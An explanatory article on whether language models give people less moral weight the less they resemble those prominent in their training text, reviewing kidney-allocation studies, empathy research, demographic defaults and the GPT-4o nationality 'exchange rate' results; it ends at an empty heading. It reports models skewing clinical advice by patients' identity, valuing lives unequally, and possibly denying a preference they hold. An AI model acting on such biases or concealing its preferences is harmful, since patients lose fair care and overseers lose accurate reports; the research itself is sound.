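# Similarity-weighted moral concern in AI systems

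## What would it mean for an AI system to care by resemblance?

Similarity-weighted moral concern is a pattern of decision-making in which a being's interests count for more the more it resembles some reference group. Psychologists have long studied versions of this pattern in people. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, may also show it. They learn to write by predicting large amounts of human text, which describes some people far more often and more fully than others. Doctors, patients and many other users consult these models on decisions that affect somebody's welfare. If training leads a model to give the most weight to the kinds of people its training text describes most, then infants, disabled people, people in distant countries and animals could all be worse off.

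Two 45-year-old patients in the same city need the same donated kidney. Each will die within a year without it, and each would gain the same number of years from it. One grew up in Ohio, the other in a village in Laos. A doctor asks a language model which of them should have the kidney. The model's training text probably describes many people like the first patient and very few like the second. If so, does that affect which patient the model chooses?

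*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) already poses cases of this form. It gave nine models pairs of patients described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Nine of the fourteen pairs were counterfactual swaps, which change one attribute, keep the rest of the case the same and check whether the output changes. They were also forced choices, since the model had to name one patient. The models mostly favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, as the human majority did, but Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, against the human trend.

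None of those attributes is a rare trait, so the study does not test resemblance. People went against the majority choice in about 17% of their answers, while the models did so in between 0.2% and 6% of theirs. A model that leans only slightly towards one patient may therefore pick that patient nearly every time, so a test of resemblance that used forced choices would show the direction of a model's preference much better than its size.

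### Patients, weights and circles

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. Both people waiting for the kidney are moral patients in this sense. A being's moral weight is how much its interests count in a decision, compared with another being's equal interests. If the model would let the Lao patient die so that the Ohioan could live slightly longer, it gives the Lao patient less moral weight.

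The moral circle is the set of beings to whom a person or community gives moral consideration. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, trace the modern image to the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who in 1869 described a circle of "benevolent affections" that widened over the centuries. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized it in 1981. Anthis and Paez also point out that the image is too simple, because concern fades along several dimensions at once, including physical distance, social distance and similarity to oneself, and can become a wish to harm the most distant beings. They distinguish the circle people report from the circle their choices imply, and the two can differ widely. For example, about 87% of American adults believe that farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do, yet about 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms.

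The same split matters for a language model. A model can readily answer yes when asked whether all people count equally, but that answer is little evidence of who it would give the kidney to. Here, "care" and "concern" refer to the moral weights that a model's decisions imply, whether or not the model feels anything.

Those weights could come from either of two stages of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers train a model to predict each next fragment of a huge body of text. Nobody tells the model what to value, but to predict what people write, it has to learn a good deal about whom they mourn, pity and ignore. In post-training, developers use example answers and feedback on the model's responses to turn it into an assistant. They can train directly against discrimination at this stage, at least in the situations they think to cover.

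Some evidence suggests that moral concepts take shape during pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept off a model's internal activity, for six moral categories such as care and fairness. Each probe yields a direction in the model's internal space. The six directions overlapped, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.26 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation), compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. This shared structure appeared early in pretraining, so a model has some organised grasp of care and harm well before anyone trains it to be an assistant. The probes did not measure whose harm registers most strongly.

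### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis fits in one line. Let a being's weight be

w = g(s, m)

where s is the being's similarity to the people prominent in the training data and m stands for the relevant facts, such as need. Similarity-weighting means that w rises with s when m is fixed: if s₁ > s₂, then g(s₁, m) > g(s₂, m).

Both inputs, s and m, are harder to define than the notation suggests. There is no agreed unit for s, and the rarity of a single trait is only a rough proxy for dissimilarity. A left-handed beekeeper from Ohio, for example, has two uncommon traits but is still close to the centre of English-language text. People also disagree about what belongs in m. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked people and models how to allocate a kidney between two patients, one of whom had damaged their health by drinking, smoking, drug use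 or poor diet. Most people gave it to the other patient. The models rated the first patient's responsibility for the behaviour almost exactly as people did (an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale, against 4.42), but mostly chose to allocate the kidney at random. People therefore counted past conduct in m while the models left it out, a difference unrelated to resemblance.

Similarity-weighting has at least four rivals, and the kidney case separates some of them better than others.

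| Hypothesis | What raises a being's weight | Prediction for the two patients | A more telling pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighting | Likeness to the people prominent in the data | Favours the Ohioan | The pairs below |
| Equal weight | Nothing, once the relevant facts are fixed | No preference; a coin toss if the model may choose one | Any pair with equal need and unequal likeness |
| Capacity-weighting | Greater cognitive abilities | No preference, since their abilities are the same | A Lao adult and an Ohioan with a severe cognitive disability |
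| Compensatory weighting | Membership of a group seen as disadvantaged | Favours the Lao patient | An Ohioan and someone from Luxembourg |
| Weighting by social role | The being's place in human life, such as pet or livestock | No preference, since both are patients | A dog and a pig |

The Luxembourg pair helps separate similarity from compensation, because Luxembourgers are rarely mentioned in most text but few readers would call them disadvantaged. If a model passes over the Luxembourger, compensation cannot explain it. If it favours the Lao patient over the Ohioan and is indifferent about the Luxembourger, compensation explains the pattern much better than similarity does. The dog and pig pair helps separate similarity from the roles people give animals. Neither animal looks much like a person, and Anthis and Paez note how much Americans care about the dogs and cats in their homes while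 farmed animals live in confinement. A model trained on what such people write could easily learn to treat dogs as companions and pigs as farmed animals.

Capacity-weighting is the rival hypothesis most easily confused with the main one. The beings most like humans, especially among animals, also tend to have the most human-like minds, so rankings by similarity and by cognitive capacity can be nearly the same. Some philosophers defend ranking by capacity, so such a ranking could reflect an ethical view rather than an accident of the data.

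Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models in 19 configurations and found some support for equal weight. Models from different families preferred random allocation, and if anything the preference grew when they reasoned at length before answering. Dickerson and colleagues had found the reverse in an older set of models, which seldom chose a coin flip even when the researchers offered one. The newer study used different models and a different attribute. Its scenarios also said that one patient had received the treatment because of the other's behaviour, which may itself have prompted answers based on fairness. Neither a preference for random allocation between a drinker and a non-drinker nor its consistency across models shows how a model would choose between people in Ohio and Laos.

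The hypotheses can also be true together. Pretraining might leave a bias towards familiar people while post-training adds a correction in favour of disadvantaged ones, and the two could cancel in a case that training covered well. The model would then look impartial in the kidney case but still serve the Lao patient less well in a more routine task, such as drafting a discharge plan, where nobody had thought to train the correction.

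### Similarity and empathy in people

Much of the reason to think models might care by resemblance comes from human psychology, but the evidence there is less clear-cut than the popular belief that we feel most for people like ourselves.

In *Moderate similarity leads to empathic concern*, Salles, Fadel and Mograbi (2023) showed 87 undergraduates a video of a weightlifter breaking his arm. One group had first watched a film about the athlete's training. A second had watched the same film with the athlete presented as a compatriot. A third had watched Olympic trivia and knew him only as "Competitor 47". Both groups that had seen the training film showed more sadness in their faces than the trivia group, which the researchers read as greater concern. But the compatriot group showed as much disgust as the trivia group, and disgust is a sign of personal distress that can make people turn away.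 Familiarity could account for much of the difference between the groups, because the trivia group had not been introduced to the athlete. Salles and colleagues describe earlier findings as mixed, and cite work by Batson and colleagues that found no significant effect of similarity on empathic concern.

There is stronger evidence that group membership affects empathy. In *Their pain gives us pleasure*, Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues (2014) studied what they call intergroup empathy bias, the tendency to empathise less with members of another group and sometimes to enjoy their misfortunes. Participants filled in a short personality questionnaire and then joined one of two teams, the Eagles or the Rattlers, supposedly based on their answers but actually at random. They then read about small events in other players' lives (a stomach ache, a good sandwich) and rated how good or bad each event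 made them feel.

When the teams were competing for a bonus, the 202 participants who passed the attention checks felt much worse about a teammate's misfortune than about a rival's, a gap of 0.79 standard deviations. The gap was 0.37 when each team could win on its own, and 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero, when the teams had to cooperate. The rivalry differed across the three conditions, but the supposed likeness between teammates did not. A second experiment added people who belonged to neither team, and the results pointed to antipathy towards rivals more than to special warmth for teammates.

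This complicates the analogy with language models. A model has no bonus to win, but it could inherit a bias of this kind from writers who had rivals. Its concern might then drop sharply for groups those writers regarded as enemies, rather than decline smoothly as people become less familiar. An obscure but harmless nation could fare better than a well-documented adversary, the opposite of what similarity-weighting predicts.

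### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the model gives the Lao patient less. Low weight is one possible reason among several. As a simplification, write the pull that a being exerts on a decision as

pull = d × w × u

where d is 1 if the model takes the being into account at all and 0 if it does not, w is the being's weight, and u is the model's estimate of what the being stands to gain or lose. An observer sees only the product. A patient with a weight of 0.8 and a correctly estimated stake of 10 exerts the same pull as one with full weight whose stake the model has wrongly put at 8.

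When d is 0, the being never enters the calculation. For example, an AI asked for a plan to drain a pond might cover pumps, permits and silt but never mention the frogs. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes a related limit on moral breadth, which is how many beings and interactions a reasoner represents. It contrasts breadth with moral depth, which is how far the reasoner follows the consequences for those it does represent. Any agent with finite resources has to trade breadth against depth, so even a perfectly impartial one will overlook somebody. A reminder is often enough to correct the error.

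Errors in u are misjudgements of feeling or need. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, gave models a persona, such as a white person or a person from Japan, and asked how strongly a character in a short story felt an emotion. The models generally predicted a stronger emotion when the persona and the character shared a race, nationality or religion. Hou and colleagues present this as a counterpart of the human empathy gap, but Cikara and colleagues found that people judged their rivals' feelings fairly and minded them less. In their follow-up with 57 people, the bias disappeared when they asked how the event made the other player feel, rather than the participant. The models misjudged the feelings themselves, and how much they would have minded a correctly judged feeling is unknown.

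A system can mismeasure need in the same way. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* discusses an algorithm whose designers used cost as a proxy for patients' medical need, and so built existing inequities into its predictions. People who struggle to get care have smaller medical bills, so they look healthier than they are. Such a system can give them less help than they need while applying the same weight to everyone.

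Only an error in w is similarity-weighting as defined above, and the kidney case suggests how to isolate it. Naming both patients rules out an error in d. Stating the prognosis in numbers helps reduce error in u, though a model may discount the numbers without saying so, for instance by assuming that the Lao patient will miss follow-up appointments. Asking it to estimate each patient's survival before it chooses would expose that assumption. Any remaining gap in how it treats the two patients is decent evidence of an error in w.

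The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Better information about how Lao patients live would correct a model's mistaken estimate of their needs, but it would not help if the model estimated those needs accurately and gave them less weight.

### Equal concern without identical treatment

Giving two beings equal weight does not require treating them the same. Under Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, like interests count equally, whoever has them. If the Lao patient speaks no English, equal concern means providing an interpreter, which the Ohioan doesn't need. A child and an adult with the same infection need different doses. A hen has an interest in having room to move but not in going to school.

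In *Some animals are more equal than others*, critics of Singer dispute the principle that animals' interests deserve equal consideration, though they agree that causing animals to suffer is wrong, other things being equal, and that factory farming needs major changes. Giving species unequal weight is therefore open to argument in a way that a preference for Ohio over Laos is not, and measuring how much weight a model gives each species cannot decide who is right.

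Identical treatment can itself be a sign that an AI system cares by resemblance. In Kanwal and colleagues' formal model, a reasoner with limited resources groups similar beings into a single unit and must then treat everyone in that unit identically. A language model trained on little text about Laos might similarly give every patient from Southeast Asia the same generic advice, while giving a patient from Ohio a plan suited to Ohio.

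All this makes raw differences in output hard to interpret. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an experiment in which Omar and colleagues ran 1,000 emergency cases through nine models, each case in 32 versions that changed the patient's social identity but not the clinical facts. The models more often sent patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often. They recommended advanced imaging more often for rich patients.

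With the clinical facts held constant, these differences have no medical justification, but they don't necessarily show which patient received more concern. Faster care looks like extra concern, while a needless invasive procedure is a harm, and a psychiatric referral for a sprained ankle might reflect a stereotype about what the patient needs. A single model can also suggest more care for one group and less for another. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of Chinese language models, Qwen suggested more transfers for uninsured patients and lower pain-medication needs for women. To infer from results like these how much weight a model gives a patient's interests, researchers first have to decide which of the two outputs would have been better for the patient.

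## Which people does the training data treat as typical?

If models do weight beings by similarity, the most likely source is their training text. The proposed explanation has four steps. Some people write far more online text than others, and that text presents some kinds of people as more typical than others. A model trained on it forms an idea of what "a person" is like, and the less a being resembles that idea, the less its interests count in the model's decisions. Researchers have measured parts of the first three steps, though on different models and for different groups. The fourth step, in which resemblance affects moral weight, is mostly conjecture.

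Training text can bias a model through the opinions of its writers and through the people it describes, from whom the model can learn what humans are usually like. Similarity-weighting depends mainly on the people described, but most of the research concerns the writers' opinions.

### The people who write

Around 6 billion people used the internet in 2025 and 2.2 billion did not, according to the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025). Internet access is only part of the imbalance in training data. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) point out in *Which Humans?* that people outside rich Western countries are also less likely to be literate, and that AI companies have a harder time collecting what they write. English dominates the text that companies do collect.

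Atari and colleagues tested whether a model's answers lean the same way. They used World Values Survey responses from 94,278 adults in 65 nations, on topics including family, religion, trust and politics. They put the same questions to one of OpenAI's GPT models (*Measuring the Machine* (2026) identifies it as GPT-3.5) and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They calculated how closely the model's answers tracked each nation's averages, and compared the results with an existing measure of each nation's cultural distance from the United States.

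The model's answers tended to be less like those of people in more culturally distant countries, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations that had a distance score. They were closest to the answers of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

Atari and colleagues think the training data is the most likely cause, but their study does not test this. The model's resemblance to a nation also rose with national income (a correlation of 0.85) and with internet use (0.69). If the amount of text a country produces were the whole explanation, we might expect internet use to predict resemblance better than income does, though internet use is only a rough measure of how much people write.

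Newer work repeats the main finding but makes the explanation less certain. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to place 12 models on a standard map of world cultures using ten survey questions. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten all landed in the half of the map that emphasises self-expression, which fits the Western tilt found before. However, for 42% of model-question pairs, the noise from rewording the prompt and from random sampling was larger than the spread between models. Changing the prompt's tone could move a model about as far as the distance between two countries.

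If the training-data explanation is right, models built for other populations should also move towards those populations. But three Chinese Qwen models stayed on the self-expressive side, and a model built for Arabic speakers was one of the two that could not be placed. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the tilt may come from the survey method at least as much as from the training data. However, they asked every question in English, and Qwen models are also trained on plenty of English text, so the result weakens the explanation without refuting it. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) gives another reason for doubt, since it found no consistent link across three families of models between skill in a language and agreement with its speakers' opinions.

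Even a firm result here would not show that models care more about Americans, because sharing someone's opinions is different from giving their interests more weight. Atari and colleagues describe people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies as more trusting of strangers and less morally parochial than most. A model that fully absorbed their outlook might even care more about distant people than one trained on a more representative sample of humanity.

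### The people described

Counting how often a text mentions each group is the simplest way to find out whom it treats as typical, but counts can mislead. English writers long used "he" for a person of unknown sex, so a text that uses "he" more often than "she" does not necessarily mention more men than women.

In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) studied how writers use words. They used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise which other words tend to appear near a given word. The embeddings came from a crawl of nearly 3 billion web pages containing over 630 billion words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, "scientist" scores 0.767 with "researcher" but only 0.036 with "instead".

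The researchers compared 30 words for people, such as "individual" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The words for people were closer to the words for men, by a medium-sized margin (d = 0.465, where d is the difference in standard deviations). The results were similar when the researchers removed words such as "he" and "man", which writers sometimes use for anybody. In another test, 538 words for personality traits were also closer overall to the words for men (d = 0.286). Words for men were about as close to traits that raters considered masculine as to those they considered feminine, while words for women were closer to the feminine traits.

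Women are half of humanity and write a great deal, but they still aren't treated as the default. The amount of text about a group is therefore a poor measure of s, the similarity term in the hypothesis.

A model learns about groups that write little, such as the very poor and speakers of small languages, largely from what journalists, aid workers and travellers say about them. This could improve as more people from these groups come online. ITU estimates that the online population grew by more than 240 million in 2025.

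Infants write none of a model's training data, and neither do some people with severe cognitive disabilities. Everything the data contains about their feelings comes from parents, nurses or other observers. Parents write about infants constantly, but observers record what matters to themselves, and a forum post about a baby who cries all night may be mostly about the parents' lack of sleep. A model trained on such posts could misjudge what the baby stands to gain or lose, even if it gives the baby's interests full weight.

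The cultural-distance studies cannot detect this problem. They compare a model's answers with those from the World Values Survey, which covers adults in private households and so has no answers from infants or from disabled adults who live in institutions.

### What a model takes "a person" to be

An image generator's defaults are easy to see, because any image of "a person" has to show a particular face. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) examines Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator that was popular at the time. Ghosh and Caliskan generated 50 images for each of 136 prompts and measured how similar the images for "a person" were to those for more specific prompts.

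| Compared with "a person" | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A man | 0.64 |
| A woman | 0.59 |
| A person of nonbinary gender | 0.41 |
| A person from Europe | 0.71 |
| A person from North America | 0.68 |
| A person from Africa | 0.43 |
| A person from Asia | 0.41 |

The gap in scores between Europe and Asia is six times the gap between men and women, even though Asia has well over half of the world's people. The software that produces these scores has known biases, but Ghosh and Caliskan also compared images by eye and reached similar conclusions.

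Two newer image generators still draw mostly white people, but they have opposite gender defaults. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images with Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, using four neutral prompts such as "a human being" and "someone". Face-analysis software classified over 96% of the people as white, and none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black or Asian. Women made up 94% of Gemini's people, while men made up 71% of GPT's. Both systems mostly drew young adults and rarely drew children or elderly people.

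The two systems differ sharply on gender even though they presumably learned from much the same web text and images, so the developers' later choices probably also affect whom each system treats as typical. The preference for white young adults is more consistent, which fits better with a common source in the data.

Language models can leave a person's traits unstated, so their defaults have to be tested indirectly. Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, had five models write dialogue for one of two characters in 100 social scenes, first with no demographic details and then with labels such as "old person" or "immigrant". If a label barely changes the meaning of the reply, the model had probably already assumed something like it. When the label described the speaker, "abled" changed the reply least among the disability labels in all five models. "Middle-aged" and "native-born"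 changed it least within their own categories in four models, and "Caucasian" in three. The models showed no clear gender default for the speaker, but they generally assumed that the listener was male.

Some researchers ask models directly how a typical person would answer. Atari and colleagues had GPT list ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal traits, as people in WEIRD societies tend to do, whereas people elsewhere more often mention family and social roles. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models told to answer a values survey as a "typical person" gave answers typical of Catholic Europe.

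### From a default person to a moral judgment

A default person could affect a moral judgment in at least two ways, the first of which is omission. A model that plans an evacuation around an able-bodied adult may make no provision for wheelchairs. Human engineers have made a similar omission in car safety. TheScienceBreaker's *Women are human too but not according to the internet* cites research that women in front-end crashes are 73% more likely than men to be seriously injured, a gap often linked to the industry's long use of crash-test dummies modelled only on men. Testing only with male dummies could produce that gap even if the engineers valued women's lives equally. In the terms introduced earlier, such an omission is an error in d or u, not in w.

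The second way would be similarity-weighting itself. A model might learn that hurting people is wrong mainly from stories about people close to the default, and then apply the lesson more weakly to everyone else. Reblitz-Richardson found that moral concepts take shape early in pretraining, which is consistent with this but does not test it.

The nearest evidence comes from generated images of emergencies. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image generators with prompts for scenes such as a drowning, an apartment fire and a fall on a subway platform, without specifying who was involved. The person in danger was male in 86% of the images, older in 8% and dark-skinned in 5%. Across gender, age and skin tone, the average departure from an even split was 22.1 points in the emergencies and 13.8 in comparable scenes without an emergency. The range of people shown by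 default therefore seems to narrow when the scene calls for someone in need of help.

Older people rarely appeared as victims, even though two of the six scenes were falls, a common cause of serious injury in old age. A model with this default might underestimate older people's need, but Tang and colleagues did not test whether an older victim gets less help, so the results do not yet show a difference in moral weight. When they specified people's traits, they varied the bystander and left the victim unspecified. A test of moral weight would vary the victim and leave the bystander unspecified, or have a model choose between victims with specified traits, as studies of choices between nationalities do.

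### Annotators and written rules

Post-training also influences a model, through annotators who write or rate example answers and, at some companies, through written rules. Both can work against what the model learned in pretraining, for instance by penalising answers that demean a minority, but they can also introduce the assumptions of the annotators and the people who write the rules.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) offers a rare comparison of models before and after post-training. The researchers had 23 models rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text was, and compared the ratings with those of human annotators from different groups. Eleven of the models came in both a pretrained version and one that had also gone through instruction tuning, a common form of post-training. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the pretrained versions matched White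 annotators better than Black annotators by an average of 0.089, and the tuned versions by 0.047. Post-training appears to have roughly halved the bias, although both gaps shrink once the researchers account for differences in the number of annotators.

The same training introduced new distortions. When Occhipinti and colleagues told the pretrained models to answer as a member of a particular group, the models' ratings moved closer to that group's real ratings for every group. But the tuned models' ratings moved further from Black annotators' ratings when the models were told to answer as a Black annotator. On offensiveness, Black annotators' ratings were 0.052 above the overall average on a 0 to 1 scale, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. The tuned models had apparently learned to expect more offence than Black annotators took. A similar overcorrection in decisions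 about welfare could produce compensatory weighting, though ratings of rude comments don't establish that it does.

There is less evidence about the effect of written rules. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), Jeripity Venkata asked three models for advice on dilemmas such as arranged marriage and care for parents, on behalf of users from ten countries. The advice was 0.76 points more individualist on a five-point scale than local survey answers would predict, and for Nigeria the gap was 1.85 points. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Anthropic's written principles, which stress personal autonomy, help explain why Claude's advice was so individualist. But GPT-5.4, from a different company, scored almost the same as Claude (0.92 against 0.89), so the principles may have made little difference.

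Post-training probably works best for groups that developers already worry about. Race, gender and disability appear in many anti-discrimination policies, so annotators are likely to watch for them. Few annotators will check whether a model neglects speakers of a small language in Laos. Infants cannot be annotators, so at this stage too they depend on what adults think to say for them. Document training, which adds text written to instil a value, could in principle fill these gaps.

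### Rare does not mean unloved

A model will not necessarily give little weight to members of a group that rarely appears in its training data, because what people write about the group also matters. For example, much of the English text about a remote village may come from charity appeals and flood reports written to make readers care. A model that learns to predict such text could come to associate the villagers with sympathy, and might even favour them over people who appear far more often in its training data.

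Tan and Lee had another model judge whether replies with demographic labels were more helpful, honest and harmless than those without. The labelled replies tended to do best when the character spoke to someone old, mentally disabled or transgender, and worst when the character spoke to someone able-bodied, middle-aged or male. Migrant workers were an exception, since replies to them from native-born characters were often among the worst. Tan and Lee instructed the judge to reward empathy, so these scores may partly reflect a gentle tone. A model could speak kindly to a disabled patient and still give that patient the lowest priority for a ventilator.

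The tone of the training text and similarity to the default person predict different treatment for some people. A prisoner from Ohio is close to the default in most respects, but much of the writing about prisoners is hostile. A child in a Lao village is far from the default, but most writing about children in need is sympathetic. If a model gives the child's interests more weight than the prisoner's when both have the same need, tone explains the result better than similarity does, although the child's age could also explain it. Comparing the prisoner with a Lao adult whom the text describes sympathetically would rule out age as the explanation.

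## Whom do models favour when forced to choose between people?

Researchers have repeatedly made language models choose who lives or who gets scarce medical care. The models mostly do not favour the people most prominent in their training data. They tend to pick Nigerians over Americans, Black patients over White ones and hourly workers over bankers, the opposite of what similarity-weighting predicts. Some of these preferences look very large, but their size depends heavily on how the researchers phrase the question. A few results also don't fit a preference for the disadvantaged.

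### From choices to exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind many of these results. They wanted to know whether a model's choices are consistent enough to come from a single scale of values. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

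The researchers then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce the choices. A utility is a number that expresses how much the model prefers an outcome. Because a model does not always answer the same question in the same way, they treated each utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The model's chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

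where Φ turns a distance along the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples went in a circle, with the model preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes in which some number of people, N, from a given group are saved. For each group they fitted a curve to the utilities:

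U(N) = a ln N + b

Here b is the utility of saving one person, since ln 1 = 0, and a is how strongly the model responds to the number of people saved. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of that number adds the same utility, so going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The researchers dropped any group whose utilities fitted the curve badly.

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one group that the model's choices imply are worth one life in another. Researchers calculate it by finding the numbers of people at which the two groups' utilities are equal. Suppose the utility of saving N people is ln N + 5.0 for country X and ln N + 2.0 for country Y. Saving one person from X has a utility of 5.0, because ln 1 = 0. Saving N people from Y has the same utility when ln N + 2.0 = 5.0, which gives N = e³, or about 20 lives in Y for one in X.

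When two groups share the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the gap in b divided by a, so it is very sensitive to a. With a gap of 3.0, the rate would be about 4.5 if a were 2 and about 400 if a were 0.5. A very high exchange rate can therefore mean that the model strongly prefers one group, or just that its choices depend little on how many people are at stake.

### GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities

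The most widely discussed result concerns GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. It ranked lives in Nigeria highest, followed by those in Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. Arctotherium, a pseudonymous researcher who later repeated the experiment on newer models, reads their chart as showing that GPT-4o valued one Nigerian life at about 20 American ones.

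GPT-4o ranked Pakistani lives near the top and American lives at the bottom, which is nearly the reverse of what similarity-weighting predicts. In the survey study by Atari and colleagues, Pakistan was among the countries that an earlier GPT model resembled least.

The ranking also closely follows average income, from poorest country to richest, as compensatory weighting would predict. However, the countries whose people answer most like GPT models also tend to be rich, so the ranking alone cannot show whether GPT-4o favours people from poor countries or people unlike those in its training data. Adding Luxembourg, as in the earlier kidney example, would help distinguish between these explanations.

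GPT-4o valued one atheist life at roughly 10 Christian lives. Christians are prominent in English-language text, so this too counts against similarity-weighting, but it fits compensation less neatly because atheists are not obviously a disadvantaged group.

### Gaps that shrink when the question changes

A critic who reran the released code objected that GPT-4o may have understood the question differently from the researchers. The researchers asked which of two states of the world the model would prefer, without saying that saving one group meant letting the other die, so a model could treat the options as two pieces of news. News that an American has recovered from malaria is partly bad, because it suggests that malaria has appeared somewhere it is normally rare. A model could therefore prefer to hear that a Nigerian has recovered without valuing the Nigerian's life more.

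When the critic rewrote the options to include who would die as well as who would live, the gaps shrank sharply. In one pair, for example, 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die under the first option, and the reverse happens under the second.

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | about 12 | about 2 |
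| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

Spelling out the consequences kept the groups in the same order but removed most of the apparent inequality between them. If a model's moral weights were fixed, spelling them out should have made little difference.

The study's first author replied that the team had deliberately asked about states of the world, not about a choice between two rescues. Terminal illness, unlike malaria, occurs everywhere, so one can infer little about a country from a case of it. The team had also tested a version stating that the patients would otherwise die, and the utilities barely changed. These are reasonable answers to the malaria example, but they do not explain why the critic's wording reduced the gaps so much.

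The first author also conceded that the models have no single set of utilities, and reported that exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering. The effect of reasoning matters for interpreting the original figures, because a model making a real decision about somebody's life would probably have a chance to reason. Hosseini and colleagues similarly found that reasoning, if anything, strengthened models' preference for allocating a kidney at random. The Center for AI Safety, where several members of the original team worked, has since applied the method to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and gives separate scores for different framings of the question.

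### A neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the ranking of nationalities depends on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders, on a five-point scale whose midpoint was "No preference". It chose the midpoint every time. When they removed the midpoint, GPT-4o again ranked the countries unequally.

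Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking is largely a product of the test. GPT-4o may be close to indifferent, in which case a very slight leaning would decide a forced choice. But it may also give a neutral answer simply because that is the respectable one. Mazeika and colleagues had warned that GPT-4o may deny preferring one nationality if asked outright, and a person with a strong bias might also tick "no preference" on a form.

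A tie-breaker can explain why a model picks a Nigerian over an American, but not why it would save one Nigerian instead of ten Americans. Offering the neutral option when the numbers are unequal would therefore be more revealing. An impartial model asked to choose between one Nigerian and five Americans would save the five rather than take the neutral option.

### Labels and the order of options

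The labels on the options can also affect which one a model chooses. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B, a small open model, almost always answered "(B)" or gave no valid answer. Nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

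Oh and Demberg traced part of the problem to how the earlier study had arranged its cases. Choosing Case 1 favoured pets over humans, the old over the young and males over females about three times as often as the reverse, so a model that always said "Case 1" would have seemed to hold all three preferences. After they balanced the cases, larger models still showed some consistent preferences. But changing the labels altered 20% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B and 53% of those from the much smaller Llama 2 7B.

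Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated this kind of bias. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whatever the option said, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders of the options turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and their fitted utilities predicted the models' choices better with this averaging.

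They also found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across different option labels, seven languages and several phrasings. This is good evidence that the model's broad likes and dislikes are stable, but weaker evidence that its exchange rates are, because the correlation covers a whole list of outcomes and can stay high even if the gap between two nationalities shrinks.

Newer models still show position bias. In a test listed in *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026), even the best of 27 models changed its answer in 19.8% of cases when the options were reordered. Experimenters can correct for this by averaging over both orders, but someone using a model to make a real decision will usually ask only once.

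### Newer models and one even-handed exception

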